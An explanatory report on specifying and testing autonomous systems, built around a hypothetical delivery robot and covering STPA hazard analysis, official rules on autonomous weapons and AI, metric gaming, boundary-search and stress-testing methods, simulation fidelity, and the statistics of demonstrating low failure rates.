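ISO calls for tests inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it. For the robot, testers could run ordinary daytime crossings, turn on a sprinkler during a night trip, and try to send the robot out in the snow to see whether it refuses. The standard leaves monitoring details and basic test procedures to others, so two makers can follow it and still differ widely in how well their systems detect the boundary. Engineers can build a separate runtime monitor to detect it.

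### Deriving requirements from hazards

A domain definition shows where the robot may operate, but engineers still have to work out what it must and must not do there. One systematic way is system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Department of Defense lists it among the methods that can help with requirements for autonomous systems. STPA treats accidents as failures of control rather than only as failures of parts, which suits cases like the Tempe crash, where no component had broken. For the delivery robot, it would go like this:

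1. List the losses that people want to prevent. Here they are an injury, damage to property and an undelivered parcel.
2. List the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss in bad enough circumstances. One is "the robot is in the path of a vehicle that can't stop gently". A collision isn't a hazard in this sense, because by then it is too late to control anything.
3. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. The robot's software commands the motors and receives camera images. A remote supervisor can stop the robot and receives video. The company sets the supervisor's rules and receives incident reports.
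4. Take each command in the diagram and ask how it could cause a hazard. STPA uses four prompts: the command is missing, someone or something gives it when they shouldn't, it comes at the wrong time, or it stops too soon or lasts too long.
5. Turn each unsafe control action into a constraint on the system.

The table applies the last two steps to the command "drive across the road".

| Prompt | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
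|---|---|---|
| Missing | The robot is standing in the road as a car approaches and doesn't drive clear | It shall leave the road before the car arrives |
| Given wrongly | The robot sets off when a car is four seconds away | It shall set off only if the gap is at least eight seconds |
| Wrong time | The robot measures an eight-second gap but sets off three seconds later | It shall set off within half a second of measuring the gap, or measure again |
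| Stops too soon | Rain blocks the robot's view and it halts halfway across | If it loses its view in the road, it shall continue to the nearer kerb |

Analysts then ask why each unsafe action might happen. The robot might set off into a four-second gap because it underestimated the car's speed. Or the supervisor might have approved the crossing using video that was four seconds old, so the analysts add a requirement that limits the video link's delay. A conventional search for broken parts could easily miss this problem, since the link, the robot and the supervisor would all be working normally.

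The fourth prompt would have been useful to Waymo because, in STPA's terms, its cars' command to wait for school buses stopped too soon. But this is easier to spot afterwards. Analysts would have had to think of including school buses, and STPA can't supply knowledge that none of them have. It also doesn't provide probabilities, so a requirement such as "It shall set off only if the gap is at least eight seconds" still needs a measure of how accurately the robot judges gaps, along with a limit and a confidence level.

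### How requirements for autonomy go wrong

According to a Department of Defense guidebook, requirements for hardware, power and communications are manageable, but those for autonomous behaviour often are not. For example, engineers may want a robot arm to avoid the objects around it while it picks up a tool.

In one version of the story, the engineers specify the behaviour in so much detail that the autonomy designer has nothing left to design. They aren't specialists in autonomy, so their requirements clash. For example, "the arm shall not contact objects" rules out "the arm shall grasp the tool". If they instead list the objects to avoid, the arm is allowed to hit anything not on the list, such as a coffee cup someone put down that morning. In the other version, reviewers strike out every detailed requirement as untestable or too vague, leaving only a general statement from which the designer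 can't tell what the arm needs to do.

A better requirement would describe the result and let testers choose the obstacles. It could read, "While picking up the tool, the arm shall touch nothing else with a force above 5 newtons in at least 99% of trials, with 95% confidence, when testers place up to ten objects of their choice within its reach." The designer can meet this with any method, and there is no list of objects to go out of date. The testers' choice of objects still affects the test result, so the designer and testers need to agree on a range of sizes and materials.

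The arm is a simple case, and the department describes a more fundamental difficulty. An autonomous system is meant to choose its own actions, and the right action in one situation is often wrong in another. Complete requirements would have to cover both the actions and the situations, but nobody writing the requirements knows all the situations. Plans for conventional equipment also leave many assumptions unstated because people can fill them in. For example, a human courier knows to keep off freshly poured concrete without being told.

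The department advises specifying what the system should do rather than how, unless the method itself matters. People tend to write their own habits into requirements. For example, "The robot shall stop and look left, then right" suits a pedestrian with one pair of eyes, but a robot with four cameras can look both ways at once while moving. The guidebook also recommends requiring only the capability needed, recording the assumed limits on use, and checking the requirements for conflicts. Requirements should also state which decisions belong to the autonomous system and which to its safety monitor or fault management, so that neither team assumes the other has handled a problem.

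This takes more work at the start and needs specialists, and the department concedes that some goals are hard to quantify. It also recommends leaving room for failure modes that nobody has documented yet. This makes sense as engineering but complicates contracts, because suppliers can price a fixed requirement much more easily than one that may change.

*Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US research organisation, recommends that such contracts require suppliers to share information about their design techniques and engineering practices. This includes identifying which parts of a system use AI that raises new problems for testing or upkeep. Otherwise, users and testers may not know that a component contains AI. A tester who believes the robot's gap estimator is a simple formula will check a few values, but if it is a learned model,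 it needs far more trials.

CNAS also wants officials to turn principles such as "equitability" into performance figures that testers can assess. For the delivery robot, equitability could become a requirement that its detection rates for wheelchair users and other pedestrians differ by no more than a stated amount. CNAS recommends that programme offices keep revising their measures with testers and operators, because a good technical score may not mean good performance on a mission. For example, an object detector's accuracy on a set of photographs could rise from 98% to 99% without improving the robot's crossings, if the extra objects it detects are all parked bicycles.

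### When one requirement works against another

Requirements for different properties can conflict even when each is sensible. In the STPA table, for example, a robot that stops whenever it can't see is safe on the pavement, but in the middle of the road the same rule leaves it in front of traffic. Engineers can resolve this conflict by making the response depend on where the robot is.

Other conflicts force people to give something up. If cars pass at random at a rate of λ per second, and the robot waits for a gap of at least T seconds, its average wait is

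(e^(λT) − λT − 1) / λ

On a road where a car passes every four seconds on average, the robot waits about 18 seconds for an eight-second gap, 64 seconds for a 12-second gap, and more than three minutes for a 16-second gap. Each second added to the required gap increases the wait by more than the previous one did. If the contract requires both 16-second gaps and an average wait under one minute, no robot can meet it on that road, however good its software is.

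Adaptability and predictability conflict in a similar way. A robot that learned from every crossing could adjust to new roadworks by the afternoon, but its test results and its operators' mental models would go out of date just as quickly. In one compromise, the fleet collects experience continuously but the company changes the software only once a month, after testing, so the robots adapt more slowly. The contract can also limit how much behaviour may change at once, for example by requiring an updated robot to make the same choice as its predecessor at 99% of recorded crossings where the predecessor was right. This limit addresses the problem with updates that Bansal and colleagues found.

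CNAS notes that performance and explainability can conflict. A system trained by machine learning may discover tactics that work better than anything people had thought of, but testers and operators may later refuse to adopt the system because they can't follow what it does. CNAS recommends that developers address this conflict early. Wood argues that users can often do without explanations, which suggests that explainability shouldn't always take priority over performance.

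These conflicts are best settled before anyone writes the limits. For example, a city might decide to accept waits of up to a minute, and then ask for the largest gap that allows this. If it leaves the choice to the supplier, the supplier will choose whatever is easiest to sell.

### What official texts demand

Governments have also written requirements, with varying legal force. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, governs autonomous weapons. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* summarises it as requiring commanders and operators to exercise an appropriate level of human judgement when using such weapons. The directive also calls for realistic testing and for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand.

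The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in civil aviation in March 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and is not itself binding. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it excludes military systems and applies to aircraft and road vehicles mainly through the separate rules for those industries. Its main requirements are for "high-risk" uses, such as AI in hiring or critical infrastructure.

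| Text | Reliability | Predictability | Understandability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt | Engagements must stay within the time and area the commander intended, or the weapon must stop or ask | Interfaces must be clear to trained operators |
| European aviation guidance | Applicants define the operating domain and show how the model performs in it | The system monitors whether its inputs are still in that domain | Different explanations for users, developers and investigators |
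| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | An "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, which makers must declare | Instructions must describe known circumstances that could create risks | Users must be able to interpret the output and use it properly |

None of the three contains a complete six-part requirement. They specify responses in general terms and leave the measure, limit and confidence level for others to set. The AI Act relies on technical standards for much of the detail. The aviation guidance comes closest because it builds on existing safety rules that contain numerical limits. For large passenger aircraft, a failure that would be catastrophic must have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

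General wording is defensible in a directive that has to cover both a missile and a mine-hunting boat. The requirement that a weapon stay within the intended time and area is more useful than a requirement for predictability, because an engineer can turn it into a test. The word "appropriate" is harder to test and leaves most of the decision to whoever applies the rule.

Two of these texts may soon change. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in June 2026 President Trump gave officials 90 days to update the directive, and that the government had not published a new version by late September. Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing some of them to December 2027 and others to August 2028. The aviation agency also began consulting on formal AI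 rules in November 2025.

In September 2026, American and Russian diplomats had the requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner removed from a draft agreement at the United Nations, according to Fakti.bg. They made the changes in about 15 hours of closed talks, to which each side brought around ten lawyers. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) adds that the two countries also removed a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Both accounts rely on a single Washington Post report, which drew on documents and three people familiar with the talks.

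Losing the word "predictable" from the text matters, even though nobody can test it as it stands. Later negotiators and engineers can make a general duty precise, but no one has to define a measure for a word that isn't in the text.

The draft was not binding. In November, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, but did not decide whether it will be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the Red Cross wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. To enforce such a ban, states would have to agree on who must be able to predict what, which is the same problem the city had with its delivery robots.

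### Who sets the limit?

How often a robot should be allowed to fail depends on what people gain from it and who bears the risk, so engineers can't determine this just by measuring how often it does fail. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace the distinction between measuring risk and deciding how much is acceptable to Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr believed that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with estimating the risk, and that representatives of the public should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper bound of about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the risks of ordinary life, and a far lower target for designers.

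Suppose the city applied Starr's upper bound to its delivery robots. A typical driver passes 200 robot crossings a year. If the robots fail at 1 crossing in 500, the driver encounters an average of 0.4 failures a year, and if 1 failure in 10,000 kills the driver, the annual risk of death is 1 in 25,000. This is within the bound. But in a city with a million such drivers, it means 40 deaths a year, and few voters would accept that for faster deliveries. A bound proposed for a power supply doesn't automatically apply to a convenience, so somebody accountable to those drivers has to decide what risk is acceptable.

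Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argue that the wrong people now make this choice. They say AI companies and some AI safety organisations use the idea of an arms race with China to justify faster military adoption, and so bring in AI systems that would not meet established safety engineering standards. They say the companies also borrow terms such as "safety case" but give them weaker meanings. They worry that the effects will spread to civilian safety standards, which often follow military precedents.

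Their claim that governments have not agreed on acceptable risks for AI, and that someone else will decide instead, is well supported. It is harder to show that thresholds have fallen, because many AI systems never had an earlier threshold to compare with. The UN talks also complicate their account of who is responsible. Diplomats from two governments weakened the text there in private, which shows that political control over the limits doesn't guarantee public deliberation.

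Another dispute is whether human performance can serve as the limit. Khlaaf and Myers West reject it for defence systems because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do. The Department of Defense lists human performance standards among the methods that can help with requirements. For a self-driving car, the comparison with human drivers seems hard to avoid, since keeping a safer car off the road would lead to more deaths. But the comparison is incomplete, because a fleet that matched human drivers on average would still need a separate limit on failures that many vehicles share.

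### When the measure becomes the target

Whoever sets the limit, suppliers will have a reason to meet it as cheaply as they can. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Suppose the city limits the robots' average failure rate to 1 in 500 crossings. In winter, the fleet has 434 failures in 100,000 crossings, about twice the limit. The company could repair the software or send idle robots back and forth across quiet roads on dry afternoons. About 123,000 of these extra crossings would add around 12 failures and bring the average below the limit, without preventing any of the 400 failures on wet nights.

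Setting a separate limit for each condition prevents this trick, but a company could still report some wet nights as dry or stop counting sharp braking as "hard" braking. A robot could meet the predictability requirement by never crossing a road. In the understandability test, programmers who have seen last year's planted faults may find this year's without understanding the software any better.

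A city can make gaming harder by pairing measures so that a robot can't meet one by neglecting the other. For example, a maximum delivery time stops a robot from meeting a failure limit by doing nothing. The city can also have someone other than the supplier count the failures, and keep some test scenarios secret. It can revise the measures when they stop tracking what people care about, as CNAS recommends for other reasons. But a supplier about to miss its target will also ask for a revision, and may have a plausible technical argument. The city should therefore record why it chose each limit, so that officials can tell whether a proposed change measures the same risk better or just allows more of it.

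## Why do testers need predictability, and how do they find where a system fails?

Users need predictability to foresee what the delivery robot will do next, while testers need it to infer from a result in one condition how the robot might behave in similar conditions they haven't tried.

### When results carry over to untested conditions

Suppose testers measure the robot's daytime failure rate at rainfalls of 0.2 and 2.2 millimetres an hour, and find 0.05% at both. To conclude anything about 1.2 millimetres, they have to assume a limit on how fast the rate can change. If p(x) is the failure probability at rainfall x, the assumption is that for any two rainfalls x and y,

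|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ K |x − y|

Here K is the most that the failure probability can change for each extra millimetre an hour. If K is 0.1 percentage points, the failure rate at 1.2 millimetres an hour is at most 0.15%, which is below the limit of 1 in 500, or 0.2%. In general, if two neighbouring tests both find a failure rate m and the limit is L, the tests can be up to 2(L − m)/K apart, which is 3 millimetres an hour in this example. If the rate can change ten times as fast, the tests have to be ten times closer together, and if this applies to two factors, testers need 100 times as many tests.

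The inference fails if the robot's behaviour changes abruptly between two tested conditions. Suppose the robot's lens wiper starts only when rainfall reaches 1 millimetre an hour, but drops build up on the lens once rainfall exceeds 0.5 millimetres an hour. Between 0.5 and 1, the robot fails at one crossing in ten. The two test results are still correct, but testers can't detect this band from them. K would have to be infinite at the point where the wiper starts, so no spacing between tests would be close enough. Testers usually have to estimate K from the same tests, and if those tests miss a jump, the robot's behaviour will look smooth.

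Sudden jumps in behaviour are a particular concern with machine learning. CSIAC (2025), a US defence information centre, warns testers that small and sometimes undetectable changes in a system's inputs can alter its outputs. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, placed fourteen roadside objects, one at a time, half a metre into the path of a simulated car, with about 8 metres of free road beside them. One driving program drove past twelve of the objects in every run, but would not drive past a vending machine and a plastic chair in two runs out of three. In another scene, the same program would not drive past a vending machine and two bins in 20 of 36 runs, including some in which nothing stuck out into the lane. It drove past every time only when the objects stuck out furthest, so its success in the hardest case did not show that it would cope with easier ones.

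Unpredictable behaviour also makes live testing dangerous. Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues (2018), in *Taming the Terminator*, point out that testers can't script an autonomous aircraft's surroundings exactly, so its behaviour during a test may be chaotic and unsafe. They fitted test aircraft with a separate program that takes over the autopilot if the aircraft breaks a safety rule, for example by crossing a boundary of the test range.

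### What random behaviour costs

If a robot's behaviour is partly random, one run isn't enough to test it under even a single condition. When a scenario fails with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a scenario that fails 5% of the time, testers need 59 runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

| Failure rate in the scenario | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
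|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If a system fails in 5% of runs under a given condition, testers who run it three times have only a 14% chance of seeing a failure. Testers with a fixed budget therefore have to choose between trying more conditions and repeating each one more often. With 5,900 runs, they could test 5,900 conditions once each or 100 conditions 59 times each, and 59 runs are enough for about a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 5% of the time.

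Some of the randomness may come from the simulator. Bulat and colleagues ran one scene five times with the same random seed in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and got two different outcomes, with scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the physics calculations diverged. Their warehouse simulator gave exactly repeatable results, so any variation there came from the robot's software.

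Testers can learn more from each run by recording the margin by which the system passed or failed, instead of just whether it passed. A robot that clears the road 0.1 seconds before a car arrives has passed, but the small margin shows that it nearly failed.

### Choosing what to test next

Testers can do only a limited number of runs, so they need a way to choose them. The table lists five methods, which differ mainly in what testers must know in advance.

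| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Designed experiment | A short list of factors and settings | The effect of each factor, alone and in combination |
| Adaptive boundary search | Ranges for a few factors, and a simulator | A map of where performance changes |
| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator, a definition of failure, and the probability of each disturbance | The likeliest sequences of events that end in failure |
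| Domain randomisation | Ranges for many factors | Results from a large, varied set of scenes |
| Failure-path testing | A list of faults and bad inputs | Evidence of how the system copes when something goes wrong |

A designed experiment varies several factors together, because changing one at a time can miss how they interact. On dry days, the delivery robot fails at 1 crossing in 10,000. Rain makes failure five times as likely, and darkness makes it ten times as likely. On wet nights the robot fails at 1 crossing in 50, but testers who measured only the two separate effects might multiply them and expect 1 in 200.

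Five factors, such as light, rain, car speed, car colour and whether a parked van blocks the view, have 32 combinations if each factor has two settings. Testing a well-chosen 16 is enough to estimate the effect of each factor and each pair of factors, if effects involving three or more factors are negligible. The Department of Defense advises testers to work in rounds, using the results of each to plan the next.

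With two settings per factor, the experiment can detect only a straight-line change between them, so it would miss the drizzle problem. Testers can instead spread runs across the whole range. *JMP BEAST Mode* (Wisnowski, Karl and Ahner, 2020) describes adding runs to such a design as results come in, because performance can change rapidly with very small changes in the inputs. Neither design tests factors that the testers did not list.

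### Searching for the boundary

Once testers know which factors matter, they can concentrate on where performance changes. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, built a tool that does this with a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that predicts performance at untested points and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The search works as follows:

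1. Run some simulations spread across the range of each factor.
2. Fit the model to the results.
3. At each untested point, combine the predicted slope, meaning how fast performance changes there, with the uncertainty of the prediction.
4. Simulate the points where both are high, refit the model and repeat.
5. Group the results by outcome, and pick out neighbouring points with different outcomes. These lie on either side of a boundary and are good candidates for live tests.

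The search uses both slope and uncertainty because with slope alone it would keep returning to the first boundary it found, and with uncertainty alone it would spread its runs evenly. On mathematical test functions with known boundaries, the tool covered nearly all of the boundary with less than half the samples an evenly spread design needed. Adding a third input greatly increased the number of samples, so the method works better with a few inputs than with dozens. Mullins and colleagues define a boundary as any large change in performance, which may not be where the failure rate crosses a limit.

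When only two factors vary, testers can trace the boundary directly. *Efficient Exploration of Autonomous Driving System Safety Boundaries* (2026) describes a method that finds one point where a simulated car goes from avoiding a collision to having one, then follows the boundary. In 35 tests on the driving software Autoware, the method found the boundary by simulating less than 11% of the grid, with no loss of accuracy.

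For the delivery robot, testers could search over light and rainfall. They might start at 10 lux, roughly the light on a well-lit street at night, where the robot is within its limit at no rain and outside it at 10 millimetres an hour. They then keep halving the interval:

- At 5 millimetres it is outside the limit.
- At 2.5 it is outside.
- At 1.25 it is within.
- At 1.9 it is within.
- At 2.2 it is outside.

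Seven tests, including the two ends, place the boundary between 1.9 and 2.2 millimetres. An evenly spaced sweep would need 33 tests to be as precise. The testers then move to the next light level and begin near 2 millimetres, since the boundary has probably not moved far. The finished map might look like this:

| Light | Highest rainfall within the limit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 lux (overcast day) | At least 10 mm an hour |
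| 100 lux (dusk) | 6 mm an hour |
| 10 lux (well-lit street at night) | 2 mm an hour |
| 1 lux (poorly lit street) | 0.5 mm an hour |

The halving method can miss failures when a quantity crosses the limit more than once. *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D Black Box Classifier Functions* (2025) justifies a similar search with the intermediate value theorem. If a continuous quantity is below the limit at one point and above it at another, it must cross the limit at least once in between. If the robot still had its drizzle problem, for example, all seven tests would miss the band between 0.5 and 1 millimetre, and the map would show drizzle as safe.

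Each of these tests also consists of many crossings. A limit of 1 in 500 requires roughly 1,500 failure-free crossings for each combination of conditions, so a grid of 20 light levels and 20 rainfalls needs 600,000 simulated crossings. Testing 11% of the grid reduces this to 66,000.

### Where driving programs fail

Bulat and colleagues needed far fewer runs because they looked for the point where a program fails half the time. They compared seven driving programs in seven kinds of scene, changing one factor at a time. A program that ran every scene needed 246 simulations, and testing all seven programs took about 220 hours on one graphics processor.

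In one scene, two parked cars left a gap that shrank in 12 steps from 3.64 metres to nothing. The researchers counted the four narrowest gaps as blocked, so the programs should have stopped. Over 12 runs each at these gaps, three programs always stopped and a fourth stopped 11 times. Two others never stopped and hit the parked cars every time, and one of these programs pushed a car up to 55 metres.

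The usual driving score, which adds points for progress and deducts them for collisions, did not show this. One program that never stopped averaged 52.2 at the blocked gaps, higher than the programs that always stopped, which averaged 38 to 41. The researchers therefore recorded separately whether a program attempted the gap and whether it got through without contact. For a tester, the dangerous region is where the program still attempts the gap but no longer gets through without contact.

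Results also didn't carry over well between scenes. When turning across oncoming traffic, each program met 29 gaps that were too short. The best program trained by machine learning waited at only 6 of them, although it had stopped at every blocked gap between parked cars.

A boundary at 50% is useful for comparing programs, but it isn't a safety limit. Suppose a car scrapes something in half its runs at a gap of 2.8 metres and in a tenth of them at 2.9. If its failure rate follows the S-shaped logistic curve that the researchers fitted, it falls to 1 in 500 at about 3.1 metres. Three runs at each width are too few to show whether the curve still holds at that width.

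### Adaptive stress testing

A map of light and rainfall leaves out the order in which things happen. A car may speed up just after the robot has set off, for example. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, search over sequences of events. At each moment of a simulation, a learning program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft, and receives a score:

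- If the run ends in a failure, it gets a fixed reward.
- If the run ends without one, it loses points according to how far the system was from failing.
- At every step along the way, it gets the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the program learns to find likely failures. Suppose the delivery robot fails when there is a drop on its lens (1 chance in 10) and a car is speeding (1 in 20), and also when it meets an unlit car (1 in 10,000). The first sequence has a probability of 1 in 200 and scores −5.3, while the second scores −9.2, so the search would report the speeding car. Without this part of the score, it might report a driver swerving onto the pavement, a crash that no robot could avoid.

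Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, running 2,000 simulations of each, and found near misses in 18 of the encounters, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond. A pilot told to climb away from the other aircraft was below it by then, and so climbed towards it.

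The researchers chose encounters that were likely to go wrong, so the 18% doesn't measure how often the system fails in service. In larger simulations, ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near misses than the system it replaced. The search helped developers by showing how the remaining near misses could happen.

This method depends on the probabilities testers supply. If they underestimate how often drivers speed, the search will favour the wrong failures. The search can also keep finding the same failure. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) addresses this by steering the search towards distinct collisions.

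*From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) compares two ways to search for collisions involving self-driving software. The new search was slower than an earlier tool, Legend, to find its first collision (20 steps against 11). Over the whole experiment, though, it needed fewer steps per collision (9 against 15) and found more types of collision (13 against 11). It took 1,333 steps to find all 13 types, or nearly 150 collisions at 9 steps each, so most must have repeated a type already found. Testers should count the types of failure a search finds as well as the total.

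### Random scenes and deliberate faults

Domain randomisation requires testers to know less about which conditions matter. Engineers first used it to train machine learning models, and testers now use it to generate test scenes. An algorithm varies the surroundings, such as lighting and terrain, and the machine, such as the noise in its sensors. It can produce combinations that a person writing scenarios would overlook.

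The results of random testing depend on the ranges that testers choose. If they draw rainfall evenly from 0 to 50 millimetres an hour, only 5% of the scenes will have less than 2.5 millimetres, which is where the robot's night-time boundary lies. Random testing also finds rare failures only by luck. If one scene in 10,000 contains a hazard that makes the robot fail half the time, testers need about 60,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing that failure. The share of random scenes that end in failure estimates the failure rate on the street only if the scenes match the robot's operational profile.

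In failure-path testing, testers break something on purpose and check how the system responds. The Department of Defense lists invalid inputs, lost network connections, exhausted memory and clashes between simultaneous processes as conditions to test. For the delivery robot, testers could repeat a six-second crossing and cut the camera feed a tenth of a second later each time. That takes 60 runs, and the robot should reach a kerb in every one. In one run, the feed might fail just as the front wheels leave the pavement, when the software could classify the robot as neither at the kerb nor in the road.

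The department wants testers to repeat these tests automatically whenever the code changes. But there are too many possible failure paths to list, and some faults have no visible effect until long after the test ends.

### Does the simulation match the street?

Most of these methods rely on simulation, so a boundary they find may reflect how the simulator behaves rather than how the robot does. Bulat and colleagues had to discard some of their scenes. In one, a vending machine tipped over as soon as the simulator placed it. In another, oncoming cars appeared so close together that they hit each other before the test car arrived. Of 23 objects they considered for the roadside, seven passed the initial checks and then tipped, rolled, sank or fell through the road. An automatic search might report such scenes as failures of the driving software, so someone has to replay what it finds.

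The Department of Defense recommends alternating between large batches of cheap simulations and a few realistic tests. The simulations show where the system clearly succeeds or fails, and testers learn little by repeating those cases on a test range. They save the expensive tests for conditions near the boundary between success and failure. If the simulated and realistic test results disagree, the simulation is usually flawed, and engineers should fix it before running the batch again.

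Testers need to compare the spread of the results as well as the average. Suppose the delivery robot overestimates the time until a car arrives by an average of 0.2 seconds, both in simulation and on a test track. The standard deviation is 0.3 seconds in simulation but 0.9 on the track. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the robot overestimates by 2 seconds or more about once in a billion attempts in simulation, and once in 44 on the track. A few dozen track runs would reveal the difference in spread, far fewer than it would take to confirm the failure rate.

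This comparison covers only the conditions on the track. A simulator that matches reality in rain may still be wrong about fog.

### What "coverage" can mean

Test reports often state the coverage that testers achieved, but "coverage" has several meanings. The Department of Defense uses it to mean the range of conditions in which people understand the system, as distinct from code coverage, the share of the program that ran during testing.

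| What testers count | Example for the delivery robot | What a high figure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code run | Every line of the gap estimator ran | The same line may work in dry weather and fail in rain |
| Pairs of settings tried | Every light level with every rainfall | Failures that need three factors |
| Share of actual use | Dry days, which are 70% of crossings | The other 30%, with 94% of the failures |
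| Share of the boundary located | A test close to every part of the known boundary | Separate regions of failure that nobody has found |

The same set of tests can have very different coverage percentages, depending on whether testers count pairs of settings or full combinations. Ten factors with four settings each give about a million combinations but only 720 pairs of settings. A few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair, which is 100% coverage of pairs but less than 0.01% coverage of combinations.

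Mullins and colleagues could measure coverage of the boundary because they had written the test functions. For a real robot, nobody knows the whole boundary, so testers can measure coverage only of the part they have found.

### Can a search show that no failures remain?

As critics of these methods point out, a search can find failures but can't show that there are none left. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that in the 82 encounters where their search found no near miss, either none was possible or the search failed to find one. *From Conflicts to Collisions* shows that a search can miss failures, since its experiment with unconstrained scenarios found four types of collision that its previous experiment had not.

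A search that finds no faults is some evidence that few exist, and testers can measure how strong that evidence is by planting faults for the search to find. They might plant 20 in a copy of the robot's software. If the search finds 18 of them, along with 45 real faults, it probably finds about 90% of faults like the planted ones, and about five real faults remain. This estimate is too optimistic if real faults are harder to find than planted ones, which seems likely because testers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

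Testers also can't turn the results of a search directly into a failure rate, because they deliberately search for conditions likely to cause failures. To estimate how many failures the city should expect this winter, they need a separate sample of ordinary conditions. They still need the search, because an ordinary sample would rarely include an unlit car.

### When an update invalidates the map

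A map of failures describes only the version of the software that was tested. Bulat and colleagues tested a warehouse robot before and after further training, in aisles where stacks of cartons left a single gap. Before the training, the robot stopped in all 15 runs where the gap was blocked, but it was so cautious that it passed through in only 11 of the 35 runs where the gap was usable. Afterwards, it passed through the usable gap in all 35 runs, but it also drove at the blocked gap in all 15 and hit something every time.

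The training had used examples from two other kinds of aisle, so nobody had set out to change how the robot behaved around cartons. Its average score across three kinds of aisle, which weighted passing and stopping equally, rose from 0.34 to 0.50. A developer who looked only at that average would have released the update. The study covered one robot in simulation, but Bansal and colleagues saw the same pattern in the programs they retrained.

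After an update, repeating the old tests near the old boundary is a sensible first check, but it won't reveal a new region of failure elsewhere. To find new failures, Lee and colleagues developed a version of stress testing that runs the old and new software side by side with the same random disturbances. The search is rewarded for finding events in which the new version fails and the old one doesn't, so testers can concentrate on what the update made worse.

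Mapping again where the delivery robot fails, across levels of light and rainfall, takes 66,000 simulated crossings. At half a minute each, that is 550 hours of computing, or less than six hours on 100 computers. A company that updates its robots once a month could do this after each update, although it would also have to repeat some of the slower tests on a track.

A system that keeps learning while in use can change between updates too. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, a change that might be barely noticeable until the vehicle reaches a dirt road. The department also warns that a system that mostly meets ordinary conditions may lose what it learned about rare but important ones. A delivery robot that keeps learning through a long dry summer could get worse at handling wet nights just before winter,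 and tests from the spring would not reveal the decline.

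## How much operating experience can establish a failure rate?

To find out how often the delivery robot fails in ordinary use, its makers have to send it on ordinary trips and count the failures. They have to keep counting for longer if failures are rarer.

### Counting clean crossings

Suppose the makers repair the robot and claim that it now fails at fewer than 1 crossing in 10,000. If its true failure rate were p, and each crossing were independent of the others, the chance of n crossings without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers choose α, the highest risk they will accept of passing a robot that doesn't meet the claim, and then require enough crossings that

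(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which means n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

With p at 1 in 10,000 and α at 5%, n is 29,956. One robot making 20 crossings a day would need about four years, and 100 such robots would need 15 days. When p is small, n is close to 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Engineers call this 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The probability that this robot meets the claim also depends on how likely it was to do so before the test, so it may not be 95%.

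Even a robot that is more reliable than required may not pass the test. One that fails at 1 crossing in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 crossings without a failure. A robot that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance.

If testers want to allow one failure, they need the chance of seeing none or one to be at most α:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ α

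| Failures allowed | Crossings needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 |
| 1 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | about 63,000 |
| 3 | about 77,500 |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for no failures, see one, and then extend the test to 47,400 crossings, the robot gets two chances to pass. A robot that fails at exactly 1 in 10,000 would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### The limits described in 1993 and 2016

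The limit for large passenger aircraft is about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, confirming it requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered running several separately written programs together, so that the others could compensate for an error in one, but showing that the programs fail independently would also take far too much testing.

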